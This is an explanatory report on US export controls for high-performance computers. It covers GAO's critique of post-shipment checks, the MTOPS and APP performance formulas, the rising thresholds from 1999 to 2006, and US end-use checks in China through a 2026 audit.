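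Officials rated 82 percent of the 428 visits, or about 350, as favorable. But 104 of the visits were to the importer instead of the company that used the goods, and officials rated 57 of those favorable. In one case, an Indian company imported thermal cameras and sold them to other Indian companies. Officials visited the importer's headquarters and relied on its word that its customers were obeying the license conditions.

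Agents also gave 62 favorable ratings, more than one in six of all favorable ratings, for items that none of them had seen. Some of the items were portable or somewhere else, and others had been built into another product or used up. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had bought thermal cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were in the field, and the agents based their favorable rating on a conversation.

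The figure of 62 probably exaggerates the problem for computers, since a server is harder to carry away than a camera. The department had also told GAO in 1999 that a favorable computer check meant someone had seen the machine. Visits to importers were a more relevant weakness, because distributors handled many computer sales and an inspector who saw only the distributor's paperwork would not have met the people running the machine.

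More than three-quarters of the agents who replied to the survey had received no training in fields including electronics, telecommunications and information security. These fields accounted for 89 percent of the checks. Twenty-two of the 26 agents said that more training in key technologies, such as computers, would help them.

About two-thirds of the agents said it was easy to assess whether a buyer of digital computers was complying with the license. The agents and the weapons laboratories seem to disagree, probably because they were thinking of different things. An agent can easily see whether a computer is in the right building, and perhaps whether it has a network connection. About three-quarters of the same agents said compliance was at best difficult to assess for information systems, a category that included software.

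Only five of the 25 companies had a copy of the license conditions. Another 13 said they knew the conditions but had no copy. Some Indian companies thought "conditions" meant the terms of sale, and one produced its sales contract when GAO asked for the license conditions. At nine of the 25 companies, the visiting officials had not asked about compliance with the conditions or tried to verify it.

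Commerce officials also told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment visit. They could not easily confirm this, because their database did not record how investigations started and they would have had to search the files by hand. A required visit in the law's first year had started the investigation of the distributor who sold two computers to a military user. That investigation had presumably not led to a closed case by then, unless the officials had overlooked it.

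### Commerce's reply and the case for deterrence

GAO's draft title said that visits provided "little assurance" of proper use. Julie Myers, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, objected in December 2003 that GAO had misunderstood the purpose of the visits. She wrote that a visit was an effective way to verify that a computer had been delivered to the stated user for the stated use, but that its findings applied only to the time of the visit and could not guarantee good behavior afterwards. She thought GAO should have judged visits together with the Commerce Department's other tools, such as license reviews and prosecutions. GAO changed the wording to "limited assurance" in the published title.

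Myers also argued that GAO underestimated how much visits helped with later license decisions. She cited a recent application that the department denied because a visit had shown that the buyer was illegally diverting crime-control equipment to China. A visit could also reveal that a company worked only for the military.

The example shows that a visit could have consequences even without a prosecution. But other Commerce officials had told GAO that industry tips and information from other agencies counted for more than visits in licensing decisions. One senior official described an unfavorable visit as the opinion of two individuals. Over three years, 81 unfavorable checks worldwide had put 53 companies on an internal Watch List, but those companies could still receive licenses. GAO also pointed out that the department itself, in guidance from June 2000, had called visits the first line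 of defense against illegal transfers after export.

The two sides were closer on the quality of the visits. Myers agreed that the department should not have rated certain visits favorable, and said that rules in force since June 2003 would prevent such ratings. The rules required teams to train before each trip and carry a copy of the license conditions. GAO replied that only two agents had received the training by December.

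Visits may also have prevented diversions because buyers expected them. GAO accepted that they might deter some misuse, which is reasonable in the case of a dealer thinking of reselling a computer, who knows that an inspector may arrive with the serial number and find the computer gone. In the countries GAO studied, officials checked only about 6 percent of licensed exports, but the computer law made a visit much more likely, at least outside China.

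Visits probably did less to deter misuse that an inspector was unlikely to notice. A weapons laboratory that feared a visit had good reason to leave the computer in a civilian building and use it over a network. The Watch List probably added little deterrence, because it was secret and companies would not know they were on it.

The high rate of favorable visits does not show how much the visits deterred cheating. Most visits would be favorable if every buyer was honest, if fear of inspection kept some buyers honest, or if some cheated and the inspectors failed to notice.

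### Did China use American computers for nuclear weapons work?

The Select Committee judged in 1999 that China "has been using high performance computers for nuclear weapons applications". It did not specify that these computers were American, but added that workstations recently acquired from the United States had greatly increased China's computing power. Later in the same chapter, the committee judged that China was "almost certain to use" American high-performance computers for nuclear weapons, which was a prediction rather than a report of a case that investigators had found.

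The published evidence was mostly about motive and opportunity. China had agreed to stop nuclear testing, which made fast computers more valuable to its weapons designers. The committee believed that China had stolen design information on American warheads, including the W-88, and that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help its scientists use that information without further tests. Chinese organizations that worked on missiles, submarines and military aircraft had bought American machines, and the United States had no effective way to check on them.

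The committee reached its conclusions by comparing China's military goals with the known uses of fast computers and with sales records. Its public chapter identifies no American computer on which Chinese scientists had run a nuclear weapons program, though the classified version may have contained more. The committee acknowledged that it had limited information on China's military use of such computers, and described diversion as possible.

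This evidence makes it likely that Chinese weapons designers used fast computers of some kind, which would be expected anyway because designers in every established nuclear power did. It is much weaker evidence that they used the American machines sold to banks, telephone companies and universities. China had built its own Galaxy and Dawning computers, which American officials rated at about 2,500 MTOPS, and the committee noted that designing a warhead did not require fast computers.

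At the Senate hearing, before the committee issued its report, Reinsch had argued that weapons designers needed little computing power. He said faster machines helped somewhat but were not a "choke point", a product without which a country could not make advanced weapons. If he was right, American computers were not decisive, but China could still have been using them. If ordinary workstations were enough, designers could also have hidden the work more easily.

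The Chinese government rejected the committee's report when it appeared. Its denial is weak evidence against the report, because the government would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true.

Visits could have settled part of the question, but while the committee was investigating, American officials had seen almost none of the high-performance computers in China. If they had visited every computer and found one in a nuclear weapons institute, they would have had strong evidence for the committee's view. If they had found every computer at the bank or university that bought it, they could have ruled out large-scale physical diversion at the time of the visits, but not use at night, over a network or by a civilian institute on behalf of the weapons program.

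Inspecting a computer's programs and outputs might have proved a particular case of misuse. The United States would have needed to monitor every exported American computer continuously to prove that there was no misuse, and it would still have learned nothing about weapons work on Chinese-made computers.

The American weapons laboratories had the same difficulty with their own computers. Chinese visitors could use some of them, and the Select Committee found that the laboratories had no effective system for auditing the programs these visitors ran. The laboratories therefore could not rule out that Chinese intelligence or the Chinese army was using American government computers to design weapons. They could examine these computers at any time, whereas an inspector in Beijing had only one scheduled visit to see a computer.

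## How ordinary computers overtook the thresholds, 1999 to 2006

By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processors had ratings of 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO. Under the 1997 law's original threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, US officials would have had to visit ordinary office computers in tier 3 countries. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the thresholds repeatedly, and in 2006 officials replaced the MTOPS formula. By then hardly any exports required a check, although the House of Representatives had refused to repeal the law.

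### How officials calculated MTOPS

The technical note in the export regulations treated a computer as a set of "computing elements", units that each carry out arithmetic. A simple processor contained one of them, and a more complicated chip contained several. For floating-point arithmetic, the composite theoretical performance (CTP) followed from three formulas:

R = 1 / t

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

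CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

- **t** is the time in microseconds that a computing element needs for one addition or one multiplication, whichever is faster.
- **R** is the element's calculating rate, in millions of operations per second.
- **WL** is the word length, the number of bits in the numbers it works with.
- **L** is an adjustment that gives less credit for short numbers. It equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.
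- **TP** is the theoretical performance of one element. TP₁ belongs to the fastest element, and n is the number of elements.
- **C** is a weight for every element after the first. It was 0.75 if the elements shared a memory. If they had separate memories, it fell in steps from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number grew, and it fell further if the links between them were slow.

In a server with four 1,000-megahertz processors that share a memory, each processor counts as one computing element and completes one 64-bit operation per clock cycle. A cycle lasts 0.001 microseconds, so R is 1,000. L is 1, so TP is also 1,000. The server's rating is 1,000 + 3 × 0.75 × 1,000, or 3,250 MTOPS. Eight processors would bring it to 6,250, still below the 7,000 MTOPS at which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a license until 1999. Ten would exceed that threshold, at 7,750.

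If the manufacturer doubles the clock speed, the four-processor server's rating doubles to 6,500 MTOPS. The rating can also rise without any improvement in 64-bit arithmetic. If the processors instead gain multimedia instructions that complete two 32-bit operations per cycle, R for 32-bit numbers is 2,000 and TP is 2,000 × 2/3, or about 1,333. Exporters had to use the highest value, so the server's rating would rise from 3,250 to about 4,333 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimated that counting such operations overstated the scientific capability of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two.

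The formula also left out much of what determines real speed. GAO's experts cited the time a processor needs to fetch data from memory and the width of the connections inside the machine. At a 1997 meeting, specialists from government, industry and universities found that the real performance of delivered systems could differ from the rating by a factor of two, but they still considered MTOPS adequate for single processors. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS needed replacing.

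### Why clusters escaped the rule

Under the technical note, exporters did not add together the performance of processors connected only by a local area network. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), exporters using either the old formula or its successor rated a cluster linked by Ethernet, the ordinary office network, by its fastest computer alone. Twenty of the four-processor servers in the example add up to 65,000 MTOPS, but when joined by Ethernet they had an official rating of only 3,250 MTOPS.

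The rule did not add together the performance of networked computers, because nearly every office had a network, and companies and universities everywhere would have counted as owners of supercomputers. But this meant that a buyer could order twenty servers, none of which needed a license, and link them after delivery. No American company would have exported the resulting 65,000-MTOPS machine as a single computer, so nobody would have reported it to the Commerce Department. An inspector checking one of the servers would have found it in the right place with the right serial number.

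In 1995 the experts who advised the government had expected clusters to do well mainly on problems that divide into nearly independent pieces. By 2000 clusters were considerably more useful. That February the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. According to GAO's summary of the laboratory's analysis, clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best integrated parallel machines, and linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The necessary system software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught students to program such systems.

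GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian facility advertised its own design for clusters of workstations, although the facility was on the Commerce Department's Entity List of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programs.

The 70,000 figure probably overstates what a cluster could do. GAO warns against multiplying the rating of one computer by the number in a cluster, because this ignores the time the computers need to distribute tasks and exchange results. Clusters were also harder to run than to build. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would be less of a problem for India and China, where skilled labor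 was plentiful and cheap, than for the United States.

Controls on large single machines could still matter for problems that could not be divided up and for battlefield systems that needed answers faster than a cluster could give them. The President's report of August 2000 acknowledged that a small number of applications needed traditional supercomputers but did not name those applications.

### The increases from 1999 to 2006

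The President could raise the license threshold immediately, but could raise the level for notices and checks only after Congress had time to review a report. The two levels in the table therefore often took effect months apart.

| Announced | Civilian buyers in tier 3 needed a license above | New level for notices and checks | New notice and check level in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | None until Congress set 2,000 MTOPS | November 1997 |
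| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS | January 2000 |
| 1 February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS | 14 August 2000 |
| 30 August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS | 26 February 2001 |
| 10 January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS | 20 March 2001 |
| 2 January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | March 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 24 April 2006 |

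Exporters had to give notice only of computers between the notice level and the license threshold, since anything faster already required a license. Until August 2000, military buyers had a lower license threshold, which rose from 2,000 to 6,500 and then to 12,500 MTOPS.

Early in 1999, an exporter needed a license to ship a 10,000-MTOPS server to a bank in Shanghai. By the end of that year, the exporter could ship it without a license but had to give ten days' notice, and officials had to visit the server afterwards. From mid-August 2000, the exporter needed neither a license nor a notice, and the law no longer required a visit. None of these changes depended on a different server or new information about the bank. The exporter still needed a Chinese end-user certificate, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001)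 kept for unlicensed computers above 6,500 MTOPS.

Advance notices ended on 20 March 2001, when the notice level rose to the license threshold and no computers fell between the two. The previous notice level, 28,000, had lasted only 22 days because it took effect after the original 180-day waiting period, while the waiting period for the next increase was only 60 days.

Post-shipment checks continued for licensed machines, and exporters still had to report every such shipment above the current level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which was on the Commerce Department's website in 2004, put that level at 190,000 MTOPS. Exporters had to count an upgrade together with the existing system, so adding 140,000 MTOPS to a 69,000 MTOPS system required an application for a 209,000 MTOPS license. Without this rule,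 a buyer could have passed the threshold through two purchases that were each below it.

Raising the levels did not immediately clear the older cases. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, testified that about 700 end-use inspections were still outstanding, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Some were for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. He also said that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced machines with potential military uses.

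Most new desktop computers in 2004 had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1997 levels, every one sold to a tier 3 country would have required a notice or a license, and then a visit, so officials had to abandon the 2,000 MTOPS level.

However, the government based the later increases on clusters and on larger machines that manufacturers could assemble from the chips in ordinary computers, not on desktop speeds. The jump to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 reportedly reflected a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, each rated at about 6,500 MTOPS. The threshold rose 27-fold between 1999 and 2002, much faster than the chips in ordinary computers improved. The fastest desktops of 2004 barely reached the license threshold announced in 1999 and had about 6 percent of the 190,000 MTOPS that civilian buyers could get without a license.

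In January 2003 the Commerce Department also began letting companies ship general-purpose microprocessors of any speed to civilian buyers in China or Russia without a license. Shipments to military buyers still required one.

### GAO's verdict in 2000

In December 2000 GAO concluded that the system for controlling exports of high-performance computers was "ineffective". The license threshold for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS, but buyers could already reach 70,000 MTOPS by building clusters from uncontrolled parts. The Livermore analysis said that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

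GAO also objected to how the administration chose each threshold. In August 2000 the manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100-MTOPS processor that autumn, and computers with four such processors, rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, soon afterwards. They expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. The administration therefore set the threshold at 28,000. It had similarly based the July 1999 levels on machines with four and eight Pentium processors, which the industry expected to have on the market a year later.

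GAO had told the Senate in May that these decisions were based on what manufacturers said they would produce rather than on what they had sold. In February the Commerce Department had defined how "controllable" a computer was by its sales volume, its type of processor, and how easily foreign users could assemble and maintain it. The department set no numerical thresholds for these factors and did not define "widely available."

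Officials had a reasonable case for using forecasts to set the level for notices and checks, because a new level took six months to come into force and one based on current sales would have been out of date by then. That delay does not justify using forecasts for the license threshold, which took effect immediately. Officials could have waited until the eight-processor computers were on sale and then seen how many companies were selling them, and to whom.

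The 1997 law required the President to cover all militarily significant uses of computers up to the new level, but GAO found only 22 in his August 2000 report. The 1998 study that officials had relied on listed 172. Of these, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change had just opened to civilian buyers. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which wrote this part of the President's report, had covered three of the study's ten categories. Its officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do their own review.

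The reports said even less about what these uses would mean for American security. They argued that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 had little experience with such applications, but did not mention India, where GAO had identified organizations that used fast computers for military work. The President's 1999 report had acknowledged that some applications in the range newly freed from controls, including aircraft design and submarine detection, would have needed controls if the computers had not been so widely available.

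The Defense Department replied that military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that many could run on nearly any computer, so examples were enough. The law required a list of "all" such uses, and the administration already had one, although giving only examples may have been good policy.

GAO wanted a panel of experts to study alternatives, and it wanted the Defense Department to work out what countermeasures American forces might need. The Energy Department supported the panel. The Commerce and Defense Departments accepted most of GAO's findings but said they were already studying the matter. When GAO asked for documents about these studies, neither department supplied any.

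GAO had collected twelve ideas from experts. A license rule based on the number of processors would have been simpler than MTOPS, but experts could not agree on what counted as a processor. Requiring a license for every machine fast enough to make the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers would have raised the threshold automatically as the market advanced. Controls on network hardware might have made clusters harder to build, but companies around the world already sold such hardware cheaply. Remote monitoring of exported computers would have depended on the buyer's cooperation, and government officials said it could not show what program a computer was running.

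Defense Department officials were considering controls that looked more promising, based on how fast data could move between a computer's processors and its main memory. These were meant to separate traditional supercomputers from machines made of ordinary parts. Industry experts estimated that companies sold only about 300 traditional supercomputers a year, few enough that inspectors could have tracked them.

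Three weeks after GAO's report, President Clinton instead raised the license threshold to 85,000 MTOPS, and the rule cited the widespread availability of clusters as a reason. GAO had complained that the thresholds ignored clusters, and the new one was higher than the performance of any cluster known to have been built. This was more consistent, but it also allowed fast single machines to be exported without a license, and those machines could run programs that clusters handled badly.

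### The attempts to repeal the law

When Clinton announced the January 2001 increase, he said he favored ending controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard existed for them. He kept the controls because the 1997 law required them, but he recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal it.

Two studies that year also recommended ending MTOPS controls. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered controls on software more practical. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, argued that no measure of a single machine made sense once users could link computers in networks, and wanted to drop controls on dual-use computers entirely.

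Computer companies argued, as Reinsch had in 1998, that exports paid for their research. They said that foreign competitors who took their customers would also have more to invest and might overtake them. Supporters of decontrol often pointed out that engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray, about a quarter as fast as a Pentium machine mass-produced by 2001.

Some of those who wanted to keep controls thought that MTOPS was an imperfect standard but better than none, and that the government could adjust it as technology changed. Others objected in principle to selling advanced technology to potential adversaries. Senator Jon Kyl said in September 2001 that the fight against proliferation had to include "some degree of self-discipline" by the United States.

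The trade figures partly support both sides. American companies sold China $780 million worth of computers and components in 2004, about 3 percent of their exports of these goods. License applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China came to only $35 million in fiscal year 2004. The remaining controls were therefore a small burden on the industry, but largely because earlier threshold increases had removed controls on nearly everything it wanted to sell. The figures show little about what keeping the 1997 rules would have cost.

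In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have repealed the 1997 requirements.

Repeal would have made little difference to most exporters by then, because they no longer filed advance notices and only computers above 190,000 MTOPS required a check. The vote mattered more for the President, who still had to send Congress a report and wait before raising the threshold again. The amendment's defeat preserved that review and the legal duty to inspect, but it did not restore inspections of the kind of computer that had prompted the law.

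### The new formula of 2006

In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments reviewed which computers they themselves used for their most demanding work. They concluded that the government could still control expensive, specially ordered machines, particularly vector supercomputers. The MTOPS formula hardly distinguished these from large collections of ordinary processors. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), which the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in December 2005 and the Commerce Department put into force on 24 April 2006:

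R = FPO / t

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

FPO is the number of 64-bit or longer floating-point additions and multiplications that a processor can complete in one clock cycle, and t is the length of that cycle. R is therefore the processor's peak rate. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind, because tests showed that vector machines achieved a much larger share of their peak speed on real problems. The number of processors is n. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second.

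Short numbers no longer count, which removes the distortion from multimedia instructions. The new license threshold for tier 3 was 0.75 WT.

The guide that the Bureau of Industry and Security published that December includes calculations for several machines. One uses Opteron processors, common chips from the American company AMD, which run at 2.6 gigahertz and complete two operations per cycle. Each processor has a peak rate of 0.0052 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. The table compares two ways of connecting 1,024 of these processors and also lists two vector machines.

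| Machine | Processors | Connection | APP (WT) | Above 0.75 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 256 servers | 1,024 Opterons, four per server | Ethernet | 0.006 | No |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 Opterons | Cray's own network | 1.6 | Yes |
| Small Cray X1E | 16 vector processors | Within one unit | 0.26 | No |
| Large Cray X1E | 1,024 vector processors | Cray's own network | 16.6 | Yes |

The first two machines have the same number of processors, and each processor has the same peak speed. The Cray's official rating is 256 times as high because the rule counted only one of the cluster's servers. Adding another thousand servers would not have changed the cluster's rating. The rule also counted only one server in clusters that used several faster commercial networks sold as standard products, such as InfiniBand. The new formula was better at identifying specialized supercomputers, but like the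 old one, it left clusters outside the controls.

Officials did this knowingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that, in setting the threshold at 0.75 WT, it had taken account of Chinese clusters of ordinary computers that were already among the 500 fastest systems in the world. Controlling the parts used in those clusters would have meant controlling goods that China could buy anywhere.

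The bureau expected the change to cut license applications for high-performance computers by six, or about 90 percent, over six months. That implies it had expected six or seven applications in that period and now expected perhaps one. In the law's first year, officials had been responsible for 390 computers. The comparison is rough because one application could cover several machines, but a single inspector could probably have handled all the computers that now required a visit.

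### What remains of the 1997 duties

The 2006 rule abolished the separate section of the export regulations on high-performance computers. It kept the duties from the 1997 law and moved them to a new section, 743.2, which requires exporters to report and keep records of shipments of computers above the current performance level to tier 3 countries.

Presidents have continued to send Congress the reports that the law requires. A report of 7 February 2011 preceded a higher APP level and a change to the post-shipment reporting rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2011). Another, of 1 June 2016, accompanied the increase in the APP level in the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016).

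The levels have risen much higher since 2006. For example, one provision lets American companies share technology for using a computer with citizens of tier 3 countries without a license. Its limit was 0.75 WT in 2006 and is 140 WT in the current Bureau of Industry and Security text, about 187 times as high.

The 1997 provisions are still in the U.S. Code, and section 743.2, "Post shipment verification reporting", was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. According to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, a company applying for a license to send a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country must still include a safeguard plan. Advance notice has had no practical role since March 2001.

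Section 743.2 still requires exporters to tell the government where such a computer went. The duty to visit the computers falls on the Commerce Department under the law itself, so the survival of the reporting rule does not show how often officials make those visits.

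## End-use checks in China since 2004

By 2006 hardly any computer exports required a visit, but American officials continued to visit Chinese buyers of other dual-use goods. For most of this period the Chinese trade ministry, now called MOFCOM, controlled the pace of visits much as it had in 1998. In 2022 the organizations that American officials had been unable to check included a maker of memory chips, several laser and optics companies, and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. In October 2022 the United States adopted deadlines for these checks, and a Chinese company could lose access to American goods if its government delayed a check past the deadline.

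### The 2004 understanding in practice

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) announced a joint working group with MOFCOM on high technology and strategic trade. A deputy under secretary of commerce and the head of MOFCOM's science and technology department would chair the group, which would meet twice a year. The two governments reported progress on visits but called "full implementation" of the 2004 understanding essential to more trade in civilian high technology, so they had apparently not yet put all of it into practice.

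The understanding is classified, but the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee described some of its terms in a 2023 report. American officials had to request a visit within 180 days of a shipment, whereas in other countries they could generally carry out a check up to five years afterwards. China could still turn a request down. It also allowed only one full-time export control officer, the bureau's title for an official posted abroad to make such visits. (The same report later mentions two officers in China, perhaps because it counts one in Hong Kong.)

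At least two of the conditions reported in 1998 had therefore survived in some form. The time limit was slightly looser than the six months of 1998, because now only the request had to arrive in time. But committee staff obtained data showing that more than 100 days could pass between a request and the visit. If the ministry told the owner about the request immediately, the owner would have had three months to retrieve a diverted item.

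From 2016 to 2021, officials made an average of 55 checks a year in China, where about 4,000 American export licenses were active. The checks equaled about 1.4 percent of the licenses, but this is a rough measure because one license can cover several shipments and some checks take place before a license is issued. The yearly average was not much higher than the 46 visits made in the second year of the 1997 law.

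Steve Coonen, a former export control official at the Defense Department, called the understanding "an invitation for diversion". The committee wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate it or restrict exports to China further. It also reported that researching Chinese companies from a distance had become harder. Chinese authorities had limited foreign access to company registration databases, and in March 2023 they raided the American due diligence firm Mintz Group and detained five of its local staff. Officials need such information to choose which companies to visit, because they can make only about one visit a week.

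### The deadlines of October 2022

When the bureau could not check a company, it usually added the company to the Unverified List. Exporters cannot use license exceptions for a listed company, and they must obtain a written statement from it before shipping it goods that need no license. In February 2022 the bureau added 33 Chinese parties at once (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds 33 Parties in the People's Republic of China*, 2022).

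On 7 October 2022, the same day it introduced broad controls on advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 31 more Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine that had passed checks. The rule, *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), also made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for putting a company on the stricter Entity List, whose members generally need a license to receive American goods.

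A memorandum issued the same day set two 60-day deadlines. If the Chinese government's inaction prevents a visit for 60 days after the bureau requests it, the bureau can put the company on the Unverified List. If 60 more days pass after the listing without a visit, the bureau starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority vote of a committee from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy Departments and sometimes the Treasury, and removing one takes a unanimous vote.

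For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began on 7 October, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. It ended on 6 December.

This policy can punish a company for something its government did. The bureau reasoned that a company it cannot visit is a greater risk, no matter who prevented the visit, and it reworded the regulation to cover companies "at significant risk" of acting against American interests. Being put on the Entity List was also an uncertain punishment. Officials normally start from a presumption of denial, but the bureau denied only 8 percent of applications to supply listed Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2022, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

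### How China responded

MOFCOM publicly opposed the October listings, as it had those in February, according to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (2022). But it also began arranging visits. On 6 December, the day the first deadline expired, Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, said the ministry had become "more forthcoming" (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)).

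Ten days later, 25 Chinese parties came off the list after successful checks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). One was a Shanghai subsidiary of the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics. The company said that MOFCOM had coordinated an American visit to the site, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In Xinhua's *China opposes US placing 36 Chinese entities on export controls 'entity list'* (2022), a MOFCOM spokesperson welcomed the removals as a sign that the two sides could settle specific concerns through communication. Another 27 Chinese parties came off in August 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023).

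The timing suggests that the deadlines worked. The bureau removed nine parties on 7 October, so China must have allowed some visits without them. But the bureau removed 25 more within ten weeks, after a period when, by its account, its requests had met with long delays. This gives some support to the view that Washington could have obtained visits in the 1990s by making computer sales depend on them.

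The same pressure failed in Russia. In December 2022 the bureau moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because it could not complete checks on them. Russia was already under severe export controls because of its invasion of Ukraine, so its government had little trade left to protect by cooperating. The bureau also moved two Chinese companies, Yangtze Memory Technologies and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, to the Entity List at the same time, but for reasons unrelated to the checks.

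Estevez was cautious about how long the improvement in China would last, and said China's attitude had changed like this before. Since 1 December 2024, a Chinese regulation has required companies to get MOFCOM's consent before they accept an export control visit by a foreign government. Companies that accept a visit without consent can face fines and suspension of business, according to the law firm Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024).

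The clause was already in a draft that China published in April 2022, so it was not a reply to the American deadlines. CISTEC, a Japanese center for trade controls, analyzed that draft in *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例案」について* (2022) and warned that companies could face conflicting demands from two governments. The clause mostly confirms existing practice, because the ministry had arranged the visits since 1998. But if the ministry does nothing for 60 days, a company that wants to avoid an American listing cannot legally invite the inspectors itself.

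China has also adopted some of the methods it once objected to. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) provides for on-site verification of end users. Covington compares the regulation's Watch List, which covers buyers that do not cooperate with these checks, to the American Unverified List. The regulation bases cooperation with other countries on agreements or on "equality and reciprocity", so China could ask for comparable visits in return.

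### The June 2026 audit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, published in June 2026, has the most detailed recent figures. It covers all 642 post-shipment verifications in the bureau's tracking system that the bureau approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The auditors checked whether officials had completed each one on time and followed up on bad results, and interviewed staff about those still open.

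| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | about 14,600 |

The number of verifications almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the bureau announced its deadlines. The increase is weaker evidence of Chinese cooperation than the removals from the Unverified List. The figures count visits that American officials approved, not those that China allowed, and they include Hong Kong, where access had long been easier. The bureau was also looking for goods being shipped to Russia through other places. Its Russia-related checks worldwide rose from 174 to 502 that year, and some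 of them were in Hong Kong. China also dropped its strict pandemic controls in December 2022, which would have made visits easier in any case.

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the tracking system. Officials had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. The auditors removed the descriptions of the goods from the public version at the bureau's request, so readers cannot tell whether any were computers or chips.

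Most of the other 76 were finished visits that nobody had formally closed. A specialist in Washington is supposed to send a favorable result to a supervisor within ten days and an unsatisfactory one within five. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. A result is unsatisfactory if officials found signs of a violation or could not complete the check. In 13 such cases, the specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the bureau's internal Watch List, so future license applications naming them would not have received extra scrutiny. In five cases, the specialists had not opened a preliminary investigation when they should have.

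The auditors blamed poor supervision. The tracking system could not alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors had to look through the records one by one, and senior officials learned of the 99 open cases only from the audit. The bureau then flagged the buyers in the 23 missed checks for extra scrutiny and followed up on the 13 unsatisfactory checks.

Replying in May 2026, the bureau accepted both recommendations, which were to monitor each verification from approval to closure and to report regularly to the assistant secretary. It rejected the overall finding that it had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler wrote that the auditors had examined only one part of enforcement, and he blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. The first point is fair, since the audit does not cover license denials or criminal cases.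 The years audited fall mostly under the previous administration, but some overdue cases were still open after the new one took office in January 2025.

### What can be compared with the 1990s

Officials selected about one export in 14,600 for a visit. The exports counted include everything Americans sold to China and Hong Kong, even farm products and other goods that no one would inspect, so the low rate does not show that supervision was weaker than in 1998, when officials checked one of the 191 fast computers shipped to China. In its March 2026 reply to a separate audit on Russia and Belarus, the bureau objected to comparing checks with total exports because most American exports are outside its authority. The number of shipments of sensitive goods would be a better denominator, but neither audit gives it.

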